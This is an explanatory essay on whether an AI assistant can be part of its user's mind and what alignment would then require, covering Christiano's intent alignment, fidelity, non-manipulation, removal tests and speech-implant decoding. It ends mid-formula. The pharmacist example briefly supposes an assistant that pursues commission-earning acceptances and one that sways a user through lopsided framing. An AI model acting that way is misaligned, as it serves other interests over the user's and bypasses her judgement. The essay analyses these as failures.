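# What alignment would mean for an AI that functions as part of its user's mind

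## What is an extended mind, and what does alignment ordinarily require?

The extended mind thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of mind, that objects outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in that person's thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, gave the thesis the form that most later writers discuss, with a notebook as their main example. AI alignment is a younger subject, concerned with building AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, were among the first to bring the two subjects together. They observed that people usually portray humans and AI as separate systems that need aligning, although much AI works as a cognitive tool that people use and completes no task alone. If such a tool were part of its user's mind, the two would no longer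 be separate, and it would be unclear what was left to align.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers start from the computer game Tetris, in which a player must judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. The player can turn the shape in imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. They cite figures from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that put a quarter turn at about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 by button. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape fits, so pressing it is part of how they judge the fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They take it as plain that the implant's contribution is cognitive, and they ask what makes the button different. The only difference is that the button is outside the skull, and whether that matters is the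 point in dispute. Under the resulting rule, which later writers call the parity principle, a part of the world is part of the cognitive process if it does something we would readily call cognitive had it happened in the head.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about processing from a second, more contentious step, which concerns particular beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, reads 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, whose memory is normal, hears the same news, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because the notebook entry explains his walk in the way that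 the memory explains hers. Saying instead that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address would add an extra step to the explanation of nearly everything he does, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote the wrong address for the museum in his notebook, so he walks to 51st Street. The two men have different beliefs about where the museum is, and that difference lies entirely in their notebooks.

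### The trust-and-glue conditions

A guidebook that someone consults once does not become part of their mind. To exclude such examples, Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case, which later writers call the trust-and-glue conditions.

Otto's notebook is constantly available, and he rarely acts without consulting it when its contents bear on a decision. Brief gaps in access, such as when he showers, don't stop him from believing what it contains, just as Inga keeps her beliefs while she sleeps. But someone who often answers "I don't know" without opening their pocket organiser has a weaker claim to believe what it contains.

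Otto can also retrieve the information easily. Speed matters little, as the invented case of Lucy is meant to show. An injury or oddity of biology has slowed her access to her own memory, but she still believes what she can retrieve. We might hesitate to say she believes it if she needed a psychotherapist's help to retrieve it each time.

When Otto reads an entry, he automatically endorses it, without weighing it as he might weigh a stranger's remark. According to *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, this matters because it seems wrong to count something as part of my mind if I do not trust it.

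Last, Otto consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did. Clark and Chalmers call it "arguable" whether belief requires this condition, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They ask whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had slipped into the notebook, but give no categorical answer. He would not if belief requires past endorsement, but otherwise a forger could give him beliefs.

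The philosopher Kim Sterelny thought this exposure to accident and sabotage was a reason not to count the notebook as part of Otto's mind, though he softened the worry in later work. The reply in the 1998 paper is that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, and nobody denies that she has beliefs because of that. This reply addresses the mere possibility of interference, but it is weaker for objects that someone other than the owner routinely alters, such as most software.

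Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet of 1998 was "likely to fail on multiple counts", except for unusually reliant and trusting users, though certain files on a person's own computer might pass. They thought other people could qualify too. In a very interdependent couple, one partner's memory could serve the other as the notebook serves Otto, and a waiter could hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. They add in passing that the waiter might also be a case of extended desire. On their account, then, something with a mind and aims of its own could still be part of someone's mind, although it is disputed whether an AI assistant has such aims.

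### Coupling and constitution

On the rival description, Otto's notebook is scaffolding, an outside aid that helps him think without being part of his mind. Both descriptions fit the same causal facts. Otto depends on the notebook, does worse without it, and has shaped his habits around it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold stress that the extended mind thesis is stronger than a claim of dependence, because on that thesis the outside process is part of the thinking itself.

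The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that the notebook's close causal interaction with a mind does not show that it is part of that mind. The metal strip in a thermostat is closely coupled to the air of the room as it expands and contracts, but no one concludes that the expansion takes place in the air. Their criterion for what is cognitive is that thought involves representations that have meaning in themselves, whereas ink marks mean something only because readers agree on how to interpret them.

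Robert Rupert argued against the extended mind thesis using the science of memory. Human memory has characteristic quirks, such as better recall of words that people produced themselves, and a notebook need not share them. A psychological category that included both would therefore have members with little in common. Rupert thinks the weaker claim that minds depend heavily on their surroundings explains everything the extended mind thesis was supposed to explain.

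Defenders reply that coupling need not make a notebook think, since a single neuron does not think either. A neuron belongs to a mind because of what it contributes to a larger system, and close coupling lets an outside object contribute in the same way. They answer Rupert that his standard is too fine-grained, because we would still say that a creature with a different biology remembered facts even if its memory had none of our quirks. Other defenders, including Richard Menary and John Sutton, drop the appeal to likeness between inner and outer resources and argue that a notebook can be part of a mind because it does what brains do badly.

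Hernández-Orallo and Vold need something like this last move for AI, because the parity argument fails when a tool does something no brain could do, leaving nothing inside the head to compare it with. But parity also kept the mind from including everything a person uses, so without it the trust-and-glue conditions have to do more to set that limit.

The reply answers the crudest version of the objection, since serious defenders of the extended mind do not argue from coupling alone. But it leaves open how coarsely to describe a mental role, and the case of Otto cannot settle that, because both sides predict that he will walk to 53rd Street. Some writers on language models have stopped trying to choose between calling a tool part of the mind and calling it an aid. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, class chatbots as cognitive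 artifacts, a label that fits either description. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a new category for the hybrid agency that can arise when a person and a model work closely together.

### Intent alignment

This debate challenges a definition of alignment from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano (2018), *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect or misjudge what H cares about and still be aligned. Alignment in this sense depends on the assistant's motives, not on knowledge or ability, so an assistant who learns more about H becomes a better assistant but no more aligned.

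In his example, A believes that H likes apples and buys some, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants, though it is mistaken about what that is. The same motive should lead A to find out more about H's preferences when the choice matters enough to H to justify the annoyance of another question. Christiano later called this property intent alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he contrasted it with the stereotypical bad case, a system that works at cross purposes to humanity because it wants a great many paperclips.

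He concedes that both halves of the definition are imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he warns against simply equating an AI's motive with whatever its training optimised, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and humans do not try to maximise it. He thinks "what H wants" is even more problematic. Other alignment researchers object to how the definition separates alignment failures from competence failures. A well-meaning AI might talk its user into bad values with wrong but very persuasive arguments. Under this definition that would be an error of competence, which makes it look less urgent than it may be.

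Christiano's definition of alignment relates two parties, an AI (A) and its operator (H), which makes it hard to apply to an AI that is part of its user's mind. He describes alignment as one approach to the risk that an AI's preferences will differ from its operator's. The approach is to avoid the difference altogether, but preferences can differ only if there are two sets of them. His fruit example also assumes that A and H are separate, because A has to guess about H. Otto's notebook and Inga's memory have no preferences of their own and make no guesses about Otto or Inga. The notebook doesn't try to do what Otto wants, and when Inga's memory misleads her, it would be odd to call it disloyal rather than inaccurate. Christiano allows that talk of alignment may be meaningless for an assistant too simple to recognise or communicate with H.

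An AI assistant is not too simple for that, and the remark about the waiter shows where the difficulty arises. If an assistant's record of a person's tastes counts as part of what that person wants, then some of H's wants lie inside A. An error in the record changes the want itself, so A counts as doing what H wants whatever the record contains. An extended belief raises the problem less sharply, because the museum stays where it is and Twin Otto will find out that he was wrong. A taste has no such outside fact to be checked against. The rest of the person still provides some check, because he may eat the dish and dislike it, but a want that he seldom tests could drift a long way.

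One could prevent this by letting H stand for the biological person alone. That restores two parties and a standard outside the machine, but it also means denying the extended mind thesis for purposes of alignment.

### An assistant with memory

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) tested these ideas on a language model in *ChatGPT, extended*, asking whether the model, rather than its user, could have an extended memory. They split 58 of Clark's publications, close to a million words, into passages and stored them in a searchable database. When someone typed a question, an application found the passages closest to it in meaning and added them to the prompt for an OpenAI model. They called the result Digital Andy and asked it 20 questions, with and without the database.

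Without the database and with a standard prompt, the model failed to identify Clark's word "wideware" and treated a question about Otto as one about a Germanic first name. When prompted to impersonate Clark, still without the database, it answered both questions correctly, so the material was evidently in its training data. This raised a redundancy problem, because the database duplicated some of what was already in the model, whereas Otto presumably has no second copy of the address in his head. Smart and colleagues thought this problem could be solved, because someone who could multiply two numbers mentally still extends the calculation if they actually use paper to do it.

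The lead author concluded that Digital Andy is not an extended system because of a problem with agency. Otto opens his notebook himself, but in Digital Andy the application searched the database and called the model, which received what it was given. There was therefore as much reason to call the model part of the application as the reverse. The three authors did not all agree on how much this problem matters, and they noted that newer models that decide when to search largely avoid it.

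A human user is better placed than Digital Andy because the human starts the exchange. In a commercial assistant with memory, software saves facts from earlier conversations and adds some of them to later prompts. For someone who uses such an assistant, the saved notes and the newly generated answers need separate treatment.

Whether an assistant meets the condition of constant availability depends on its user. The assistant is available on a phone at nearly all hours, but the condition is met only if the user seldom acts without consulting it when it is relevant. Some people now work this way in one field, such as programming or correspondence, but few do so in every part of their lives. Clark and Chalmers allow the mind to extend within a specific domain, so a heavy user can meet the condition there.

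Ease of access holds for the answers, which arrive in seconds. It is less certain for the notes, because the software chooses which ones to bring up, whereas Otto leafs through his notebook himself. That choice can depend on details that users don't see. When Smart and colleagues asked Digital Andy about Clark's cat, Lolo, it answered correctly with its archive cut into paragraphs but failed to recognise that Clark had a cat when the same archive was cut into longer sections. They do consider a helper who looks things up for Otto, and they think the notebook might still count if the helper acts on his request or anticipates his needs. Whether a given assistant anticipates needs that well would have to be tested.

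*Extended Cognition and the Internet*, a review of the debate, reports Clark's doubt that even mobile access to Google qualifies as part of the mind, because people critically evaluate search results instead of endorsing them automatically. An assistant's answers also come from outside and deserve the same scrutiny. But the automatic endorsement condition concerns what users do, not what they ought to do, so a person who accepts each answer without checking it meets the condition. This gives the least critical users the best claim to an extended mind. Designers should therefore not treat the trust-and-glue conditions as a specification, since one way to meet them is to discourage checking.

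Past endorsement is the condition an AI most clearly fails to meet. A note the user dictated meets it, much as Otto's notebook entries do, but a summary the software wrote without the user seeing it does not. A new answer cannot meet it, because there was nothing to endorse before the user asked the question. Dropping the condition, as Clark and Chalmers permit, would remove this objection to unseen summaries, but a new answer would still not be a standing belief, because it was not stored anywhere beforehand. The better case for new answers rests on the Tetris example, which suggests that the exchange may be part of a process of reasoning while it lasts, whether or not it counts as belief.

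Few ordinary users, then, have an assistant that qualifies as Otto's notebook does, though a heavy user's own dictated notes come close within one domain. The conditions themselves are not settled. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a further condition for AI, and philosophers disagree over whether a tool must also go unnoticed in use to truly extend the mind.

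### If the assistant is only scaffolding

Even if Adams, Aizawa and Rupert are right and no assistant is part of anyone's mind, the designer of an assistant's memory has the same reasons to keep the user's own words separate from the software's guesses, and to let the user see and correct what has changed. Twin Otto's wrong notebook entry sends him to 51st Street whether it is his belief or only misleads him.

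A user can also still depend on a device that is described as part of their mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as an external element, coupled to a person, that enables or improves their thinking and whose removal takes away all of that benefit or more. "Or more" covers atrophy, where the user ends up worse off than before they had the device. Hernández-Orallo and Vold accept the extended mind thesis, but an experimenter can apply their definition without taking a view on where the mind ends, by removing the device and observing how the person thinks and fares. They recommend that developers build extenders so that users can be separated from them without being disabled.

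What such a test finds depends on how the person uses the system. They use translation as an example. Someone who hands a whole novel to a machine has outsourced the job, and someone who studies the machine's phrasing until it becomes habit has learned something and no longer needs the machine. In between is the translator who works with the system every day, leaves it the easy passages, translates the ones it tends to get wrong, and produces better work than either could alone. Only this translator has what they call an extender. Without the system, the translator would lose that improvement and perhaps some skill at the easy passages.

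If the assistant is scaffolding, Clark and Chalmers's suggestion that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes have the same moral weight as interfering with the person no longer applies. The puzzle about A and H also disappears, because they are separate again, like an assistant and an employer, and Christiano's definition applies as he wrote it. The daily translator is still a hard case for that definition. A system that supplies every passage on request is trying to do what its user wants, but the user may slowly lose the ability to manage without it. Whether that counts against the system's alignment depends on whether the user wanted to keep the ability, which the system would have to ask or guess.

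## Which goals would an AI have to meet if it were part of the mind?

Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for a person, A, who has a device, E, as an extension, such as the translator who works with a machine every day. (In Christiano's definition, A was the AI.) They write A+E for a person and a machine that collaborate. Such a pair may do better work than either could alone, but the designers did not build the machine to change how the person thinks. In A[E] there is one thinker, who approaches the task differently because of the device.

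They place extension between externalising a task, which means handing it to the machine, and internalising the machine's method, which lets the person do the task without the machine.

| Notation | Arrangement | Example from translation |
|---|---|---|
| A←E | The machine replaces the person | A publisher runs a whole novel through a translation program |
| A with E as a subscript | The person has internalised the machine's method | A translator uses phrasing she picked up from the program |
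| A[E] | The device extends the person | A translator works through each text with the program and corrects it where it tends to fail |
| A+E | Person and machine collaborate | A translator and an autonomous system each take half the chapters |
| A[∅] | The extended person without the device | The program is down and the translator has a deadline |

Hernández-Orallo and Vold regard the device's lack of autonomy as crucial to calling the result an extension rather than a collaboration. Their own list of future extenders fits this condition poorly, since it includes assistants that answer a person's email and plan their day. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) treats their examples as thinking distributed over a person and a device, which does not require the device to become part of that person's mind. Whether the device is an extension or a collaborator affects which alignment goals make sense,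 because a collaborator may have aims to compare with the person's, while an extension in the strict sense has none.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold also warn about A[∅], the person without the device. People tend to spare themselves mental effort, so the more a device can do, the less they may practise, which leaves them vulnerable if it fails. This danger may stay hidden while they have the device, because they may perform very well with it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue for this but did not test it. They add that a company's interest in profit could favour devices that take over thinking faster than their users gain from them. They want certifiers to examine an extender while it runs, and especially when it changes or stops.

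### What makes memory and perception serve a person

Inga's memory and eyesight can serve her well or badly, even though neither is trying to do anything for her. The ways they can fail suggest goals for a device that does similar work.

Inga's memory works when it returns what she learned. If she learned 53rd Street but recalled 51st, she would walk to the wrong place. If she decided to see the exhibition but recalled deciding to skip it, she would stay home and think that was her choice. Fidelity is the degree to which a device carries out the user's own reasoning or intention without substituting another. A system fails on fidelity when its output depends on considerations, or a way of combining them, that the user neither supplied nor would accept as her own if she saw them.

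Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for something close to this, which they call cognitive alignment. They want AI that reasons as its user would with enough time and information, and that reports its reasoning truthfully. Matching a person's choices is not enough. Developers who model people's decisions often assume that a person gives each factor a weight and adds up the results. But researchers who interviewed decision-makers found that many use thresholds instead, so one factor can settle the matter once it passes a limit. A weighted sum can agree with a threshold rule in most cases without reproducing how the person decides.

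Because people misreport their own reasoning, Keswani and colleagues suggest combining several methods of finding out how a user thinks. An experimenter can ask her about her reasoning, hide the facts of a case behind panels and record which ones she opens first and returns to, and change a factor she called important to see whether her choice changes. The experimenter can also test the device by changing factors. If its answer changes with something the user says doesn't matter, it isn't following her reasoning. Researchers can check speech implants more directly, because they often know which sentence the person is trying to say.

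The AI need not match its user perfectly. Keswani and colleagues cite research on military triage in which medics would delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who gave priority to his own group. A standard of fidelity would likewise need to rule out some differences, however closely the AI matched its user in other ways.

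They also asked 150 people in the United States about three imaginary AIs of equal accuracy. One could not explain how it decided, another explained a process foreign to human thinking, and the last explained a process modelled on human reasoning. A statistically significant majority preferred the human-like process in five of 16 areas, including bail decisions and advice on moral dilemmas. But the participants read that this AI reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would, and such a person might not reason as they do. The survey came closer to asking about fidelity in a question on self-driving cars and kidney allocation, where more than a quarter rated it essential that the AI decide as they themselves would with enough time and information. This suggests that some people want fidelity, but the survey did not examine whether they would decide better with it.

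A tool has transparency-in-use if a skilled user does not notice it while using it. A driver with scratched glasses sees the scratches as well as the road, and they take some of the attention she needs for driving. Beginners notice every tool, so a system lacks this property only if practised users still have to attend to the system itself, for instance by rewording a request until the system interprets it correctly.

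Vold and Hernández-Orallo's follow-up chapter, *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, adopts the philosopher Richard Heersmink's list of dimensions for describing how closely a person and a tool are integrated. The list includes procedural transparency, which is roughly how effortlessly the person operates the tool, and informational transparency, which is roughly how effortlessly they take in what it presents. Both are matters of degree and depend on the person as well as the tool.

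Engineers often use "transparency" in a different sense, to mean inspectability, a user's ability to examine a system's workings or sources. A driver doesn't need to understand the engine, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold think an extender needs only an interface whose use can become a habit, like the buttons of a calculator. But when Keswani and colleagues surveyed people about a device that makes decisions, over half rated truthful, easily understood explanations as essential or very desirable.

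Non-manipulation is the absence of influence on a user's beliefs or wants that bypasses the user's capacity to assess it. Even an accurate, effortless memory could be used against its owner. Suppose someone could make the museum's shop come to Inga's mind whenever she thought of a friend's birthday. She would recall nothing false and notice nothing odd, but someone else would have chosen what she thought about. Vold and Hernández-Orallo see a danger of such influence in devices for mental illness, which might keep a patient under control by prompting her to act without giving her any reason to. They find this especially worrying if the device is part of her mind, because that is where she forms her intentions.

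A system fails the goal of non-manipulation if it changes what its user believes or wants by means she cannot weigh as a reason. Because the definition concerns how the change happens, a system can fail even if nobody meant it to steer anyone. An evaluator can test for this by giving users the same reasons in different arrangements. If their choices change with the arrangement, something other than the reasons influenced them. Almost any list fails this test slightly, since every list has to put something first. A consistent push in one direction is worse than an effect that random ordering would cancel out.

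### Taking the device away

A system could meet all three goals while its user slowly lost the ability to think without it. The removal test addresses this by checking how the user thinks and fares once the device is removed.

Suppose a translator scores 60 on some measure of quality before she has the device and 80 with it. If she scores 60 again without it, she has lost the whole benefit, and the device was an extender as Hernández-Orallo and Vold define one. If she scores 45, her own skill has atrophied. If she scores 70, she has internalised some of what the device did, and their definition doesn't cover this case because it requires her to lose all of the benefit. Losing the benefit cannot count as failing the test, because then every extender would fail. A user fails if she ends up worse than she started, or if the loss puts her in danger. The test therefore needs a score from before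 she had the device, or from similar people who never had one.

A low score without the device is weak evidence of how well someone manages with it. Vold and Hernández-Orallo describe a group of inner-city Alzheimer's patients who did so badly on standard tests that doctors expected to move them into full care. Yet the patients were coping alone at home, and doctors who visited found that they had filled their homes with notes, labelled photographs and open cabinets as memory aids. The tests had measured the patients without these aids (A[∅]), although they lived with them (A[E]). The disease would also lower the unaided score whatever aids they used, so a fall in that score would be evidence that the aids caused atrophy only if similar patients without them declined less.

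Removing the AI can do harm, just as Alzheimer's patients often get worse after moving out of their homes. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting someone's active reasoning environment needs a justification proportionate to what it cuts off, even if the system is only scaffolding. Vold and Hernández-Orallo favour planned, temporary removal, so that users can compare how they do with and without the device, as people do when they take out their hearing aids. They think this would help users keep an accurate idea of their own abilities, because a device can give its user unfounded confidence.

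### Judging the device or the pair

Intent alignment is a property of the AI. To establish it, an evaluator has to find out what the assistant is trying to do, and the user matters only as the person whose wants it should serve. Fidelity and transparency-in-use depend on both the assistant and the user, so an assistant can have them with one person but not with another who reasons differently or has had less practice. Non-manipulation concerns the assistant's influence on particular users, and the removal test examines the user alone after the assistant has had its effect. To certify a model on any of these last four criteria, a developer would have to study the people who use it.

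Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and treat misalignment as a property of the whole human–AI system. They concede that nobody has directly validated their framework. One measure they propose is the mutual information between a person's decisions and an AI's over repeated use, which is how much one set of decisions reveals about the other. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it would be just as high for a user who copies her device as for a device that follows its user. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to know what the user would have decided before she saw the device's answer.

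*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets aside whether a language model is part of the mind and asks two practical questions: what the coupled system achieves (A[E]) and what coupling does to the unaided person (A[∅]). A later article by Hernández-Orallo, in *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, puts more weight on the first question and proposes assessing people by what they contribute to the human–machine teams in which they will work. This makes sense while the team stays together. But scoring only the pair can hide a bad device, because a careful user catches its errors. To detect a bad device, an evaluator would have to test the same user with different devices.

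### A job offer

Suppose Joan, a pharmacist, is offered a job running the pharmacy at a larger hospital. It pays a fifth more than her present job but would keep her at work four evenings a week. She has used an AI assistant for years, and it stores her notes, drafts her pros and cons, and suggests a choice. *Doom Researching* (2026) grades these ways of handing thinking to an AI. Retrieving a fact leaves the judgement with the user, summarising replaces part of her work, and letting the AI decide the conclusion replaces the judgement itself. Joan's assistant does all three, so it fits more than one line of the notation. Her stored notes come closest to A[E]. If she follows the suggestion without reading the reasons, the arrangement is closer to A←E.

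Under intent alignment, the assistant succeeds if it looks up what Joan has said about work, asks her about anything important that is unclear, and suggests what it thinks she wants. It would still succeed if it misjudged her and suggested the wrong job, as in Christiano's example of the apples and oranges. It fails if it is pursuing some other goal. For example, the company that runs it might earn a commission on every offer a user accepts, and the assistant might have learned to pursue acceptances.

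Joan told the assistant that she would never take a job that kept her out more than two evenings a week. Suppose that the assistant instead gives every factor a weight, adds them up, and finds that a job's extra pay outweighs its four evenings a week. It has made an honest mistake about what she wants, so it is still aligned with her intent, but it has failed on fidelity by replacing her rule with a different one. She may never have noticed the difference, because none of her earlier offers involved evening work. An evaluator could expose it by raising the pay in the job description and leaving the evenings at four. Under Joan's rule the answer would still be no, but the assistant would rate the job more highly. Fidelity is a separate goal from intent alignment even if Joan wants the assistant to follow her rule, because an assistant that tries to follow the rule and fails is still aligned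 with her intent.

Her notes can fail on fidelity too. She once wrote that she had hated managing the night team, and the assistant shortened this to "dislikes managing people". If that line appears among the cons, she may take it for her own settled view. A faithful assistant would show her the original sentence.

Treating the assistant's suggestions as Joan's own reasoning because it is part of her mind would make fidelity impossible to fail, since whatever it concluded would count as her conclusion. *AI as IA* (2025) considers a similar reply to the worry that an AI adviser on moral questions delivers finished conclusions "on a plate", namely that the user did the reasoning because the adviser is part of the user. It finds a stronger reply in users' ability to weigh the adviser's justification and overrule it. An evaluator can keep the standard independent of the assistant by having Joan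 write down her reasons before she sees its list. After years of use, the assistant may have influenced even those reasons, and then nobody can say exactly how she would have reasoned without it.

Joan might instead want a second opinion from something that reasons differently. An assistant that argued against her would then be doing what she wants, and it would fail on fidelity only if it presented the argument as her own. If the argument is clearly labeled as the assistant's, it is a collaborator's contribution (A+E) and should not be judged by fidelity.

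Transparency-in-use succeeds if Joan spends the evening thinking about the hospital, the pay and her family, rather than explaining again which job she has now and rewording her question until the assistant finds the note from last spring. If it fails, she will lose some time and patience but might still reach the right decision. The danger is greater when the assistant meets this goal but not fidelity, because she is then less likely to stop at the line about managing people.

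The list could also manipulate her even if it were accurate and followed her rule. Suppose it gives every advantage as an exact figure, such as the rise in her monthly pay, and every drawback as a vague phrase, such as "some evening work". If Joan comes to want the job because of this contrast, and would not have wanted it with exact figures on both sides, the wording swayed her in a way she had no chance to weigh. The assistant avoids this by describing advantages and drawbacks in comparable terms and giving the reasons for its suggestion, so that she can reject them.

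In the removal test, some weeks later, Joan explains to a friend without the assistant's help why she took the job or turned it down, and helps the friend weigh her own job offer. Joan passes if she does this as well as she could have before she started using the assistant. If she can only say that the assistant suggested her decision, she may have lost something even if the decision was good.

Her stored notes need a different check, because practice can't protect them. If the company closes the service, she loses years of notes at once unless she has exported a copy. An update to how the assistant condenses her notes could also change what she thinks her past views were. Vold and Hernández-Orallo compare modifying an extender to modifying the brain, and they want manufacturers to get the user's informed consent before any update.

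## How is fidelity to a user's intention measured in speech implants?

Fidelity is easier to test in speech implants than in an assistant like Joan's. A speech neuroprosthesis turns the brain activity of someone who can no longer speak intelligibly into text or sound. Developers can show the person a sentence, ask them to try to say it, and compare the output with the sentence. These devices only record from the brain, unlike the stimulators that can alter a patient's mood or drive. But most of them contain a language model, so their output depends on what people usually say as well as on what the user is trying to say.

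### From attempted speech to text

When a paralysed person tries to talk, the part of the brain that controls the lips, tongue and larynx still becomes active, even years after the paralysis began. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes recordings of this activity in T12, a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. She can still make sounds but not intelligible words. Surgeons had placed four small electrode grids in her cortex, and the usable signal came from the two in an area that controls speech movements.

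The electrodes pick up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons, and a computer counts the spikes in short intervals. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the counts to estimate the probability that T12 is trying to make each of the 39 phonemes, or speech sounds, of English. The researchers trained the network on what were eventually 10,850 sentences that she had tried to read aloud from a screen. Nobody could hear in her attempts when one sound ended and the next began, so the researchers used a training method that does not need the timing.

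The network got about one phoneme in five wrong and tended to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways. A language model then combined the phoneme probabilities with statistics on which English words tend to follow one another, and picked the most likely sentence. T12 saw the words appear as she spoke. When she finished, she pressed a button and a program read the result aloud. Later systems add a larger language model that re-ranks the candidate sentences at the end.

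### What the trials measured

The standard measure is the word error rate. Researchers count the words they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the intended sentence, and divide by the number of words in the intended sentence. The result does not depend on meaning. If someone tries to say "I'm not fine", the outputs "I'm fine" and "I'm not good" both have an error rate of one in three, though only the first reverses the meaning.

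The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) reports an early trial from 2021 in which a man who had lost his speech after a stroke produced about 15 words a minute from a 50-word vocabulary, with a median error rate of 25.6%. T12, a participant in a study by Willett and colleagues, had an error rate of 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, at 62 words a minute. The researchers thought 24% was probably still too high for everyday use.

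Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, doubled the number of electrodes in the speech area. For their participant, a man with ALS whom later papers call T15, the error rate with a 125,000-word vocabulary was 9.8% on the second day of use and 2.5% some months later. The researchers left the first test out of their results because he cried with joy when his words appeared on the screen, and they stopped to let him and his family celebrate.

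These figures come from sentences the researchers chose. In conversation T15 chose his own, so the researchers had to work out what he had meant. They did this for 925 of 1,189 sentences by asking him, considering the context and examining the phoneme probabilities, and found an error rate of 3.7%. They suspect that leaving out the other sentences overstated the error rate, but it could also have understated it if those sentences were decoded worse. In one session they checked all 43 sentences with him and found an error rate of 2.5%, which is better evidence but from a much smaller sample.

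In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed T15 for nearly two years. He used the implant at home without researchers present and kept a full-time job, producing 183,060 sentences at 56 words a minute. Because nobody was there to confirm what he had meant, he rated each sentence himself. He counted a sentence as correct only if every word was right, so "cat" in place of "cats" ruled it out. By his ratings, 53.3% were right at once, 12.9% were right after he corrected them, and 26.1% were mostly correct, by which he meant that about two thirds or more of the words were right. The researchers had no independent check on these ratings.

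| Trial | Setting | Words per minute | Result | Who established the intended words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues | T12, prompted sentences | 62 | 23.8% word error | Researchers chose them |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | T15, prompted sentences | 32 | 2.5% word error | Researchers chose them |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | T15, conversation | – | 3.7% word error where known | Researchers, partly by asking him |
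| Card and colleagues, 2026 | T15, prompted, speaking with voice | 31 | Under 1% word error | Researchers chose them |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | T15, prompted, mouthing silently | 50 | 3.5% word error | Researchers chose them |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | T15, at home | 56 | 53.3% of sentences fully right at once | T15 alone |

At home, T15 switched to mouthing silently because it tired him less, so the error rate below 1% does not describe how he came to use the implant. His sentences averaged about 11 words. If each word had a 96.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 68% of the sentences would contain no error, but he reported only 53.3%. Part of the gap may come from older versions of the decoder and from very long utterances, but Card and colleagues also say that accuracy in free conversation was not consistently as high as with prompted sentences.

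### When the usual sentence is the wrong one

Suppose a user tries to say "I'm not fine". Her brain signal is three times as probable if she is trying to say that as if she is trying to say "I'm fine". But before any signal arrives, the language model gives "I'm fine" ten times the probability of "I'm not fine". Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios, so the odds in favour of "I'm fine" are 10 × 1/3, or 10 to 3. That is a probability of about 77%, so the system prints "I'm fine".

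The arithmetic is right if the ten-to-one ratio is right for her, but the model learned that ratio from other people's text. If she is talking to a doctor about a new symptom, the two sentences might be equally likely beforehand, and then the same signal would make "I'm not fine" 75% probable. Even with the right ratio, the implant outputs "I'm not fine" only when the signal favours it by more than ten to one. The errors therefore mostly affect things she seldom says, which may be what her listeners most need to hear.

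The word error rate can be low even when a device ignores what its user intends to say. Suppose a user tries to say "I'm fine" ten times for every "I'm not fine". A device that ignored her brain activity and always printed "I'm fine" would miss only the "not", one word in 23, for an error rate of 4.3%.

Real decoders all use the neural signal, but much of their accuracy comes from the language model. T12's phoneme error rate was about 20% with both vocabularies, so the much lower word error rate with 50 words came from having fewer words to choose among. When Willett and colleagues later processed the same recordings with a better language model, the word error rate fell from 23.8% to 17.4%, though the phoneme estimates were unchanged. They note that the network often produced sensible strings of phonemes before any language model was applied, and conclude that good decoding doesn't rely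 too heavily on the language model. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026), citing earlier work, attributes much of the improvement on a public benchmark for these decoders to language modelling rather than to better extraction of the neural signal.

Such improvements give users more of the words they intended, but the remaining errors can be hard for anyone else to spot because the output reads like ordinary English. T15 rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only mostly correct, and "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" incorrect. A fairer test of fidelity would include sentences to which the language model assigns low probability, some of them negations, and would report their error rate separately.

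### Weaker models, alternatives and confirmation

Decoders already have a setting for how much the language model counts. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (2026), which tests ways of re-ranking candidate sentences on T15's recordings, gives the score of a sentence *h* as

ℓ(*h*) = λ*a*(*h*) + *g*(*h*),

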